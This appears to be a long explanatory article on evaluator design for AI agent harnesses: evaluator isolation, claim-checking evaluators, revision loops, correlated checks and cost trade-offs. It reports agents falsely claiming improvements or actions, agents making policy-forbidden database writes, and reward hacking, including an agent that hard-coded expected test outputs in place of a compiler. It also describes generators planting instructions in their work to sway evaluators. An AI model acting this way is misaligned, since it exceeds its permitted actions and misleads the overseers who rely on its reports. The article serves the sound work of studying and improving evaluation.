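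Park and Choi also tested this barrier before every run. The measuring side held a secret string, and the run began only if the harness could fetch the string and the agent could not, either over the network or from its own files. In every cycle, the harness then searched the agent's output and files for the string, and it never found it. They also recommend logs that software can add to but not overwrite, so that nobody can later rewrite a failure as a success, though they did not test this separately.

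A generator can still address an isolated evaluator through the work itself. A document may contain a false statement that all its figures have passed an audit, or an instruction to approve it. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that such text could mislead the parts of their evaluator that rely on a model. Code that compares two stored numbers is not affected by such text, which is a reason to use code wherever a criterion allows.

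### Sauron: claims, sources and receipts

An evaluator with full access may still look in the wrong place or draw a conclusion that its evidence does not support. Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron, published in October 2026, to address both problems. The house-savings report can illustrate Sauron's five steps.

1. A small model groups the rubric's criteria by the evidence they are likely to need and writes a short guide to the run. Criteria about the Amazon total and about whether the agent consulted the Chase bank account go together, because both depend on the same account data. The guide suggests where to look but cannot count as evidence.
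2. For each group, an investigating agent sends queries to the trace and the state, both of which remain outside its context. It might first search for "Amazon" and then open one event. Sauron limits the size of each result, but the investigator can request the next part of a long event.
3. The investigator proposes claims, each with the exact location of its source. For example, it may claim that the stored savings goal is $20,000 and cite the field that holds it. A separate component retrieves the source and checks the claim. Code compares exact values, while claims that require interpretation go to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. If the check fails, the investigator gets the reason and can revise the claim.
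4. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion. Sauron accepts it only if verified claims support it.
5. Sauron saves a receipt with the verdict, the verified claims and their locations, so a person can trace a rejection back to the two conflicting Amazon totals.

If the investigator runs out of budget, Sauron marks the remaining criteria as unmet and notes that evidence is missing. Before accepting a claim that the agent never used a tool, Sauron uses code to check the complete list of tool calls, because an empty search result does not prove the claim.

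Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four other evaluators on 100 personal-assistant runs. Two people had judged 2,586 criteria, agreeing on 95% of them before a senior annotator settled the rest. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, and F1 treats these as the positive class. All the evaluators used GPT-5.6 Sol and saw the agent's final reply. The false-alarm rates below are approximations calculated from the published error counts.

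| Evaluator | Further access | F1 | Unmet criteria caught | Met criteria rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and trace | 0.96 | 97% | 2% | $298 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 94% | 4% | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | 92% | 4% | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 83% | 31% | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 | 86% | 60% | $235 |

Autorubric, which read only the reply, caught most unmet criteria but rejected almost a third of those the agent had met. A short reply often does not mention everything the agent did, and a judge without other evidence may count the omission as a failure. If each false alarm starts another revision, Autorubric costs more than its low price suggests. Agent-as-a-Judge had the same kinds of access as Sauron and did worst, so access alone does not make an evaluator accurate.

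In a second experiment, researchers planted 13 kinds of fault in recorded runs, such as a missing tool call or a false claim of having performed an action. They paired each of the 637 faulty versions with a clean version of the same run. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf caught 74% with 7% false alarms, even when given the full trace.

In one kind of fault, a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the state. Sauron correctly classified the clean and faulty versions in every such pair. Gandalf with the trace flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones, although it could inspect both the tool's report and the state. Sauron was weakest on ordering faults, where an action came after the final reply instead of before it. Autorubric classified all of these correctly when it received the whole trace as text. An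 evaluator that searches a record in pieces can therefore miss a fault that is plain in the full sequence.

The 97% figure probably overstates how well Sauron detects natural faults. On TRAIL, a collection of agent runs with real errors marked by people, Sauron found 73% of the marked locations in the larger set of runs, compared with 53% for Gandalf. Sauron also cost about twice as much as Gandalf. Its F1 for identifying the type of error was only 0.53, though that task is harder because the evaluator must choose among 21 types and has no state to inspect. The planted faults and the 100 runs also came from a single agent model doing personal-assistant work, and Sauron's developers designed the fault test.

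Sanayei and colleagues then tested Sauron on 860 criteria, removing one part at a time. Removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing the claim checks lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Placing the whole trace in the investigator's context raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost. A developer on a small budget should therefore provide access to both sources first. Claim checks are easier to justify when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences or someone will need to audit the verdict later.

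Better access would remove few of Sauron's remaining errors, because 62 of its 65 disagreements with the human labels were over how to read the criterion. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. Sauron rejected a report that said "next billing May 22" because the year was missing. A developer can fix that sort of error by rewriting the rubric or telling the evaluator how literally to read it.

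### Missing rules and missing facts

An evaluator can recognize some faults in the trace only if it knows what the agent was allowed to do. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 episodes of the airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, the customer-service simulation that Advani also used. In one episode, the agent cancels a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy forbids it, and the conversation ends politely. The trace shows the forbidden database change as an ordinary, successful tool call.

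Im's main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each conversation with its tool calls. When it judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's own check of the results on only 56.2% of episodes. So repeating a judgment is a poor test of whether it is right.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 episodes by hand and found 11 forbidden writes. The main judge passed all 11. It passed 10 when given the full conversation, and all 11 when also given the policy. Im compared these results with those of a stronger judge and of a simple rule that uses no model and checks whether the task calls for a write and whether one occurred.

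| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

Giving the policy to the weaker model made almost no difference. With the policy, the stronger model caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. When Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf guidance on banking conventions, it also found more unmet criteria and raised more false alarms, but the shift was much smaller. After adding a policy document to an evaluator's context, a developer should measure the false-alarm rate again.

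The rule's perfect score on the 11 writes is weak evidence of its value, because Im selected those episodes using the same condition the rule checks, that a write occurred in a task that called for none. Its two false alarms are more informative. The rule also requires someone to specify in advance which requests should lead to a write, and it doesn't check what is written. It caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. Most of those it missed contained a write that the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule is an easy addition to an evaluator, especially for requests that should never change anything, but it cannot replace one.

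Im also tried to stop forbidden writes before they happened. A checking model inspected each proposed write, and in the strictest version the harness blocked the write if the agent could not satisfy the checker after two corrections. Agents without these checks made forbidden writes in 11.1% of episodes, and the checks did not reduce that rate significantly. In retail, where forbidden writes were rare, the strictest version tended to make results worse, though not significantly.

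In two retail episodes, the checking model raised mistaken objections because it had not been given the relevant evidence. It received only a summary of the conversation, made from the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. If this exceeded 6,000 characters, the harness kept only the last eight messages. In one episode, the customer asked for a legitimate change to an order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, past the 800-character limit, and the checker repeatedly rejected the change because nothing it received confirmed the status. In the other, the customer had proved their identity early in the conversation, but those messages had dropped out of the summary, so the checker objected that the customer was not authenticated.

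Im did not measure how many other failures had this cause, but 59.4% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters. Sauron also shortens what it retrieves, but its investigator can see that material is missing and ask for it. Im's checker had to decide from the summary it was given. An evaluator that works from a summary needs a way to open the original, and a harness should not treat a claim as false just because the summary omits it.

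### Outcomes outside the work

For some goals, even complete access to the trace and state doesn't settle whether the agent met the goal. Park and Choi gave an agent a sign-up website and asked it to increase sign-ups. After each change, a program simulated visitors and counted sign-ups based on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether it had a clear call to action. The agent never saw this formula. In each run it proposed six changes, and the harness kept a change only if the evaluator accepted it.

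Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs for each. The first accepted the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but could not see the sign-up counts. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default. The third accepted a change only if sign-ups rose. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of those cycles brought none.

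| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Improvements rejected | Highest average sign-ups | Final average sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge without outcomes | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Sign-up count | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the third evaluator used the same count that determined whether a change was an improvement. The main finding is the judge's errors, though they come from only 18 cycles. It accepted 4 of 10 unhelpful changes and rejected 3 of 8 improvements. All four of the unhelpful changes it accepted reduced sign-ups. In one, the agent added a styled banner and a list of benefits. The judge considered this a clean change that would make signing up easier, but the count fell by 23 because the page had become larger.

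The same judge made no errors on a second task, where it could see in the page itself whether a change had succeeded. The page had to meet five stated requirements, such as having an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted exactly the changes that met more of these requirements. This suggests that its errors on the first task came from missing information, since it could measure the size of a page but had read nothing that showed how size affected sign-ups.

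These results add a requirement to Anthropic's condition, because an evaluator is worth most when the generator is unreliable and the evaluator also has access to evidence that separates success from failure. The agent could not reliably raise sign-ups alone, so the task met Anthropic's condition. With the strong judge, the site ended with more sign-ups than under self-assessment, but the judge let the site get worse after reaching its best version.

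The generator may not need that evidence. In three additional runs, Park and Choi told the generator only whether the harness had accepted each change, without the sign-up figures. The average final count was 110, close to the 113 with full feedback, but three runs are too few to show that the figures don't help the generator.

An outcome measure can also reward the wrong thing. In one cycle, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. The judge rejected the change, objecting that the site would collect unverified sign-ups, which a real organiser might well consider a loss. But the count rose by 7, so the rejection was wrong by the experiment's standard. Accepting only changes that raise the count would also block routine maintenance that leaves it level, and improvements that need several steps before they raise it.

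Park and Choi consider outcome checks not worthwhile for short, one-off tasks or for tasks where the finished artifact shows whether the agent succeeded. The case is stronger for a loop that runs for weeks. Their experiment followed a real project in which a loop that judged its own work accepted all 57 of its evaluated cycles over about six weeks, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or did not change. Outcomes are harder to interpret on a real website than in the simulation, which reused the same random numbers for its visitors so that chance could not reverse a result. A real site would need enough visitors to distinguish the effect of a change from ordinary variation, and the harness would have to wait for them before giving a verdict.

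## How verdicts lead to revisions

After an evaluator correctly rejects an output, the generator's revision may fix the fault, miss it or break something that worked. The harness therefore has to determine what feedback to send the generator, when to stop revising and which version to deliver.

### The loop and its stopping rules

A harness with an evaluator can run the following loop.

1. The generator produces a version of the work, and the harness saves it.
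2. A fresh evaluator judges this version against the rubric.
3. If the evaluator approves, the harness delivers the version and stops.
4. If the evaluator rejects, the harness passes the reasons to the generator, which revises the work. The loop then returns to step 2.
5. If the loop reaches its limit without an approval, the harness stops and reports that the work did not pass.

Outcomes, the service behind the brief on car charging, runs this kind of loop. Anthropic limits the loop to 3 iterations by default and allows up to 20. Each evaluation cycle ends with one of five results.

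| Result | Cause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | The work meets the rubric | The session stops |
| needs_revision | The evaluator found gaps | The agent starts another iteration |
| max_iterations_reached | The loop hit its limit | The agent takes one last turn to acknowledge this, without another evaluation |
| failed | The rubric does not fit the work, for example because it contradicts the task | The session stops |
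| interrupted | Someone interrupted the session | The developer can set a new outcome |

The session ends in much the same way after the third result as after the first, so a program that collects the files without reading the result may deliver a rejected draft as finished work.

Some products, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, use a lighter check. In Claude Code, a user can type /goal and a completion condition. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. If it is not yet met, the model gives a reason, which the agent uses as guidance for its next turn. The small model has no tools, so it is a text-only judge. It can confirm that all tests pass if the agent ran them and the results appear in the conversation. For the volunteer form, the condition would have to require the agent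 to query the database and show the rows.

Claude Code also stops the loop if the agent replies for several turns in a row without using a tool. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends adding a cap, such as "stop after 5 tries". With /goal, the user writes this cap into the condition, and the small model judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached it. This makes the cap less reliable than one the harness counts.

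The similar feature in Codex has no separate judge. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the working model must check a goal against files, test results or other evidence before marking it complete. When the budget runs out, Codex must summarise its progress and what is blocking it, and the goal does not count as complete.

### The effect of one round

Whether a round of this loop improves the work depends on two rates besides the evaluator's catch rate h and false-alarm rate f. The repair rate, r, is the share of rightly rejected outputs that the revision fixes. The damage rate, b, is the share of wrongly rejected outputs that the revision breaks.

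In the first section's example, the evaluator rejected 24 of 40 faulty outputs and 6 of 60 sound ones. If r = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the revisions fix 12 outputs and break 1.2 on average, so the number of sound outputs rises from 60 to 70.8. In general:

change in reliability = (1 − p)hr − pfb

This is Zhang's formula for self-revision with hr in place of R and fb in place of H. The change is positive when p is below hr / (hr + fb), which is 0.94 at these rates. If the generator's reliability starts at 0.97, one round lowers it to 0.96.

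The rates above are illustrative, but *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) uses the same formula and measures most of its terms on a commercial product that edits spreadsheets. The product recalculates each workbook with separate software, and a small trained model compares the results with the task. On 397 tasks, this check flagged 8 of the 40 faulty workbooks and none of the 357 sound ones, and revision repaired 6 of the 8. The detection rate h was therefore 0.20, the repair rate r was 0.75 and the false-alarm rate f was 0, and the share of sound workbooks rose by 1.5 percentage points. The repair rate comes from only eight cases, and the company was evaluating its own product. Even so, better detection could help more than better repair, since catching the 32 missed faults could add up to 8 points, while repairing the last two flagged workbooks would add half a point.

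*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) shows that a retry improves the work on average only if the evaluator's precision, the share of its rejections that are correct, exceeds b / (r + b). At the rates above, the break-even precision is 29%, so an evaluator can be wrong in most of its rejections and still improve the work, provided that revisions rarely damage sound outputs.

An evaluator with high precision does little to improve accuracy if the generator cannot fix the errors it flags. Hegde tested this with Llama-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023, which solved 27.8% of a set of school mathematics problems. A detector flagged 540 of the model's 1,319 answers as wrong, and 87.6% of those flags were correct, yet no retry policy raised accuracy significantly. Retries repaired only 12.3% of wrong answers, and Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would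 have recovered only 66 answers.

These problems were well beyond what the model did reliably alone, so they met Anthropic's condition. The loop still failed, and the formula explains why. A low p leaves many faults to repair, but whatever makes p low may also make r low. An evaluator helps most on tasks that the generator often gets wrong at first but can get right once it knows what is wrong.

### What the generator needs from a rejection

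How often a model repairs a flagged error depends partly on what the feedback tells it. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, a 2026 study of models answering questions about chemical compounds, one checker compared claims with a database and supplied the correct value when it found an error. The models repaired 80–97% of the errors it flagged. When another checker flagged errors without supplying a value, only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct, because the models often guessed another wrong value. The two checkers did not flag the same errors, so some of the difference may be because one set was harder to fix.

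Most evaluators do not have the right answer, but they can report what they did, what they expected and what happened. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) tested four models on 32 problems that models had most often failed, and gave each model the error messages and failed test cases from its own programs. All four solved substantially more problems than in a single attempt, though DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini gained more than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. Part of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

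A report that the volunteer form doesn't save entries is more useful if it describes the test entry and the database query that failed to find it, because the generator can then repeat both after its revision. The report should probably also list the criteria that the work already meets, so that the generator leaves those parts unchanged.

Nowicki and Bhat point out that if the evaluator finds the same kind of fault in every round until the loop reaches its limit, the generator probably can't act on the feedback. Rewriting the rubric or the feedback format is then more useful than raising the limit.

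### Repeated rounds

If the harness judges every output again in each round and the four rates stay the same, reliability after the next round is

p(1 − hr − fb) + hr

Repeated rounds move it towards hr / (hr + fb), whatever the starting value. At the example's rates, this limit is 0.94, and each round closes 32% of the remaining distance to it.

But the loop described above stops at the first approval. It never rechecks the 16 faulty outputs that the evaluator accepts in the first round, so its results level off much earlier. The table compares the two designs at the same rates.

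| Rounds | From 0.60, all rechecked | From 0.60, stop on approval | From 0.97, all rechecked | From 0.97, stop on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Long run | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

If the loop stops when the evaluator approves an output, most of a reliable generator's sound outputs pass the first check and avoid unnecessary revision. With an unreliable generator, the faults that the evaluator misses in the first round mostly determine how much the loop can improve the results, and allowing more than two or three rounds adds little.

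Several papers use the same kind of model for self-correction without an evaluator. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models the same questions again for up to five rounds. Accuracy curves calculated from a single round closely matched the measured results, and changing the initial accuracy did not change the final accuracy. *MarkovScale* (2026) also treats each revision as a move between a correct and a wrong answer, and *Correction and Corruption* (2026) tracks the same two rates of repair and damage.

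The rates can also be far worse than in the example. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) deliberately used an unsuitable repair prompt with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on school mathematics. Five compulsory rounds of repair reduced the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 11.6%. In another test, the share fell from 72.7% to 9.7% despite a much better verifier, because the harness revised every answer regardless of the verdict. With a suitable prompt, five compulsory rounds raised the share from 74.0% to 87.5%.

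Wu and colleagues then let the harness stop when the estimated expected damage exceeded the estimated expected repairs. Under the unsuitable prompt, this gave 72.2% correct answers after an average of 0.72 rounds, which was far better than five mandatory rounds but not significantly better than no repair.

### Faults that survive every check

The calculations above assume that the evaluator is as likely to catch a fault it has already missed as any other fault. In practice, the faults that remain after a check are mostly those the evaluator tends to miss.

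Suppose the evaluator always catches the same 60% of the generator's original faults and never catches the other 40%. The first round still raises reliability from 0.60 to 0.71. But 16 of the 100 outputs will stay faulty after any number of rounds, so reliability cannot exceed 0.84, even if the harness rechecks everything. A fresh evaluator on the same model will probably miss many of the same faults.

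*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates the size of this error for a harness that delivers an answer only if several checks all accept it. In the paper's example, half of the answers are wrong, each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average, and the correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer is 0.3.

| Checks | Wrong answers among those accepted, if checks are independent | With correlated checks |
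|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

After five checks, assuming that the checks are independent understates the share of wrong answers about twentyfold. These figures come from a mathematical model that Han tested on synthetic data, and real evaluators may be more or less correlated. The calculation also assumes that the checks never reject a right answer. When Han dropped this assumption, further checks could eventually make the accepted answers less reliable, because they removed right answers faster than the remaining wrong ones.

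Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind. For the volunteer form, querying the database once would help more than rereading the page five more times. A developer can estimate the correlation between misses in repeated checks by running the evaluator twice on a set of the generator's faulty outputs and counting how often it misses the same fault both times.

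### Keeping the best version

A loop that always delivers its latest version can lose a better earlier one, as happened in the web design experiment and in Park and Choi's simulation. The harness should therefore save every version with its verdict and be able to restore any of them. For an application, it should save the database along with the code, because older code may not work with a database that a later version has changed.

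Choosing the best version is also a judgment, and noisy scores can make a worse version look better. Wu and colleagues collected eight accept-or-reject votes on each version and replaced the current best only if the new one received at least five more accepting votes. In one setting, where the evaluator could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, five compulsory repairs reduced the share of correct answers from 80.3% to 5.7%. With the voting rule, the share fell only to 79.3%. The rule also blocked some real improvements. With the suitable repair prompt, the share reached 81.0% under the voting rule, compared with 87.5% under compulsory repair.

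*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule with GPT-5.5 on customer-service tasks. The model first wrote its own judges from the public documentation. If these judges rejected an attempt, the harness condensed their reasons into one instruction and the agent tried again. An attempt that passed took precedence over one that failed. Otherwise, the second attempt replaced the first only if its score was higher by a set margin, either 0.15 or 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the experiment.

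The judges were very strict, passing only 6% of the work on airline tasks although well over half of it was correct. Yet retries raised success from 62.0% to 66.0% on airline tasks, from 81.6% to 83.3% on retail tasks and from 70.2% to 76.3% on telecom tasks. On a set of app tasks, success fell from 90.5% to 89.9%. These results come from single runs, but in five repeated comparisons on both kinds of task, removing the second attempt lowered success by 7.8 points on average.

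Keeping the best version reduces b in the one-round formula. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary attempt but seldom damages the result, so a harness that can restore earlier versions can use a stricter evaluator. Keeping the best version still depends on the evaluator recognising it. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, the agent sometimes produced a correct attempt that the judges did not select.

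### Rising scores without better work

A generator that revises in response to an evaluator gradually fits its work to what the evaluator detects. If the evaluator measures quality imperfectly, the scores can rise while quality stays level or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without training or intent to deceive.

It also undermines the assumption that h and f stay constant. If they did, and the evaluator was better than chance, its pass rate would fall whenever the share of sound outputs fell. A pass rate that rises while quality falls means the evaluator is now missing a larger share of faulty outputs or rejecting a smaller share of sound ones.

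*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 both to edit college application essays and to judge them. After each of five rounds, the editing model received the judge's scores and comments. Three people also rated each version, and no one rated more than one version from the same series of edits. The judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round.

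The same model stayed close to the human ratings when it judged each essay without the earlier rounds. The gap was clear when the editor and judge saw the same number of past rounds, but not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. It was also smaller with GPT-4. This supports using a fresh evaluator in each round, although the models are old and essay quality is partly a matter of taste.

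More recent agents show a related problem with software tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification already required. The difference between the two pass rates shows how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

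Agents on every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size was only a rough predictor. Stronger models had smaller gaps. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share information, though each type of query worked alone.

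In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the expected output for each visible test. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the version with the best visible score, so it chose the table. Keeping the top-scoring version is therefore safe only if the score reliably measures how well each version works.

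Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but deliberate exploits such as the table were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together, which could also reflect a lack of skill. Either way, a developer who saw only the visible score would overrate the program. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap.

*SpecBench* used fixed tests. An evaluator agent can try different inputs each time, which should make memorised answers less useful, but its feedback gradually reveals what it checks, so there is still pressure to fit the work to those checks.

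### Hidden tests, fresh evaluators and human samples

A developer can hide some checks without hiding the requirements. The developer should tell the generator that the volunteer form must save every entry, but can leave out the names that the final test will submit. Once the harness returns the details of a failed hidden test, the generator can fit its work to that test too. The developer should therefore keep some tests for the final decision, or report only which requirement failed.

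Making more tests visible is a less dependable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. The extra tests probably help more when the agent can build the combined features but has had no reason to than when the features are too hard for it.

Using a fresh evaluator in each round avoids the shared history that made scores drift in Pan and colleagues' experiment. The harness can still check separately that the faults from the previous round are gone.

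People should also review a random sample of the work the evaluator approved, without seeing its scores. If a reviewer finds no faults in 30 approved outputs, up to about 10% of all approved outputs could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. A small sample can therefore reveal that an evaluator has been badly misled, but it can't establish that the evaluator is reliable. Repeating the review after a change of model or rubric would show whether approvals have become less trustworthy. Comparing outputs that passed at once with those that passed only after several revisions would show whether approvals that follow repeated revision are less trustworthy.

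## When the gain exceeds the cost

A loop that improves the work on average may still not be worth using, because every check and revision takes tokens and time. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) gives Anthropic's condition for when it is worth using. The paper also describes how the engineer who ran the web design experiment built two larger programs, with enough detail to show where the money went.

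### The game maker

Rajasekaran asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program in which people could make and play simple retro video games. The one-sentence request listed a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects), character behaviours and a playable test mode. Both a single agent and the harness with a planner, a generator and an evaluator started from this sentence alone.

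| Set-up | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked right at first. Its panels wasted much of the screen, and it did not include an instruction to create sprites before filling a level, but the serious fault was visible only in play mode, where characters appeared but did not respond to any key. The link between the code that defined the characters and the code that ran the game was broken, and nothing on the screen indicated this.

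The harness produced a more ambitious program. Its planner turned the sentence into a specification with 16 features spread over ten sprints, adding animation, sound, shareable games and an AI assistant for designing levels. This time Rajasekaran could move a character and play. But the character overlapped a platform after jumping onto it, a wall too high to jump blocked the way through a level, and the program still did not explain that sprites had to be created first.

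The evaluator had found faults that a quick look would have missed. The rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended. The delete key did not remove a selected character, because the code required two settings and a click changed only one. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. The program's unit tests had not caught this last fault, according to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two of Rajasekaran's colleagues (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026).

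### The music program and the newer model

Rajasekaran then tried to make the harness cheaper. After a radical cut, it no longer matched its original quality, and it was unclear which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out during this work. It could build coherently for more than two hours without sprints, so Rajasekaran moved the evaluator's check to the end of the build. He tested the new arrangement by having it build a browser program for composing, recording and mixing music.

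| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First check | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second check | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third check | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

In the first check, the evaluator praised the design and the built-in AI assistant but reported that several core features were display-only. The clips would not move, the instruments had no controls such as synthesizer knobs or drum pads, and the sound effects had no graphical editors. In the second check, it found that the record button lit up but did not record from the microphone, and that users could not split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge. The finished program could arrange, mix and play music, and its assistant composed a short piece from typed requests. However,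 Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator could operate the controls but not judge the music, which Prabaker and Wilson report was poor.

The three checks cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The two rebuilds that followed cost $42.77, about four times as much. Checking and revising raised the bill by 74% compared with stopping after the first build. A developer who budgets only for the evaluator's tokens will leave out most of the cost of using one.

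According to Rajasekaran, the evaluator's usefulness depends on whether the generator can do a task reliably on its own. With Opus 4.5, the builds were at the edge of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator caught meaningful faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more alone, so the evaluator became unnecessary overhead for many tasks that had previously needed a check. It still helped with the parts of a build that remained at the edge of the generator's ability, such as the half-finished features of the music program.

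Other parts of Anthropic's harnesses have become unnecessary in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work early as its context filled, so developers had the harness clear the context and start a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Rajasekaran dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* and *Agent Harness Design* (2026) both conclude more generally that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

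Prabaker and Wilson use measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to illustrate how far the limit has moved. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from about one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to about twelve for Opus 4.6. A model that succeeds half the time is far from reliable, so the limit in Anthropic's condition must be at shorter tasks than these.

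### How far the builds support the condition

The game maker comparison used one run of each kind, so chance could explain some of the difference. The person who judged the two programs had designed the harness and knew which program it had produced. The music program was a different task with no single-agent run for comparison, so its lower price does not show that the simpler harness is more efficient.

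The harness also added a planner at the same time as the evaluator. The planner accounts for the 16 features, since the single agent never received a specification like the one it wrote. When Rajasekaran later tried the harness without the planner, the generator started building at once and produced a program with fewer features. Rajasekaran does not report a run with the planner but no evaluator, which would show what the evaluator added. The working play mode is the best evidence for the evaluator, because the evaluator tested the game by playing it, but a longer build to a fuller specification might have produced a working game anyway.

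The harness cost 22 times as much as the single agent, not counting the engineer's time spent tuning the evaluator. Prabaker and Wilson present it as an expensive experiment, not an efficient default. Both builds are consistent with Anthropic's condition, but they can't be used to test it because nobody measured how often the generator succeeded alone or how much a working program was worth.

### The break-even condition

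Suppose a sound result is worth V more to the developer than a faulty one, a check costs C, and a revision costs D. The gain from one round is V times the change in reliability. The developer pays for the check every time, but for a revision only when the evaluator rejects the work, which happens with probability (1 − p)h + pf. The round is worth its cost when

V·[(1 − p)hr − pfb] > C + D·[(1 − p)h + pf]

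The table uses V = $100, C = $4 and D = $5, and the earlier illustrative rates of h = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

| Solo reliability | Change in reliability | Value of the change | Expected cost | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.108 | $10.80 | $5.50 | 80% |
| 0.90 | +0.012 | $1.20 | $4.75 | 40% |
| 0.97 | −0.010 | −$1.04 | $4.58 | 16% |

At 0.60 the round earns about twice what it costs. At 0.90 it still improves the work slightly, but the developer pays about four times what the improvement is worth. At 0.97 the developer pays to make the results worse. Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives the reliability at which a round just breaks even:

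p* = (V·hr − C − D·h) / (V·(hr + fb) − D·(h − f))

With the figures above, this is 0.78. It depends heavily on the value of the result and on whether the harness can discard a damaging revision. If it can, b is zero.

| Value of a sound result | Break-even reliability, b = 0.2 | Break-even reliability, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| $50 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| $100 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
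| $1,000 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.94 | 1.00 |

So what counts as "reliably" in Anthropic's condition depends on the task and the harness. A generator that is right 90% of the time is reliable enough to go unchecked on a $100 task, but not on a $1,000 task. If the generator is right 97% of the time, a check on the $1,000 task is worth running only if the harness can undo the damage from false alarms. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for rounds of discussion among several agents, and proves that the threshold approaches 1 when an external check blocks nearly all the harmful changes.

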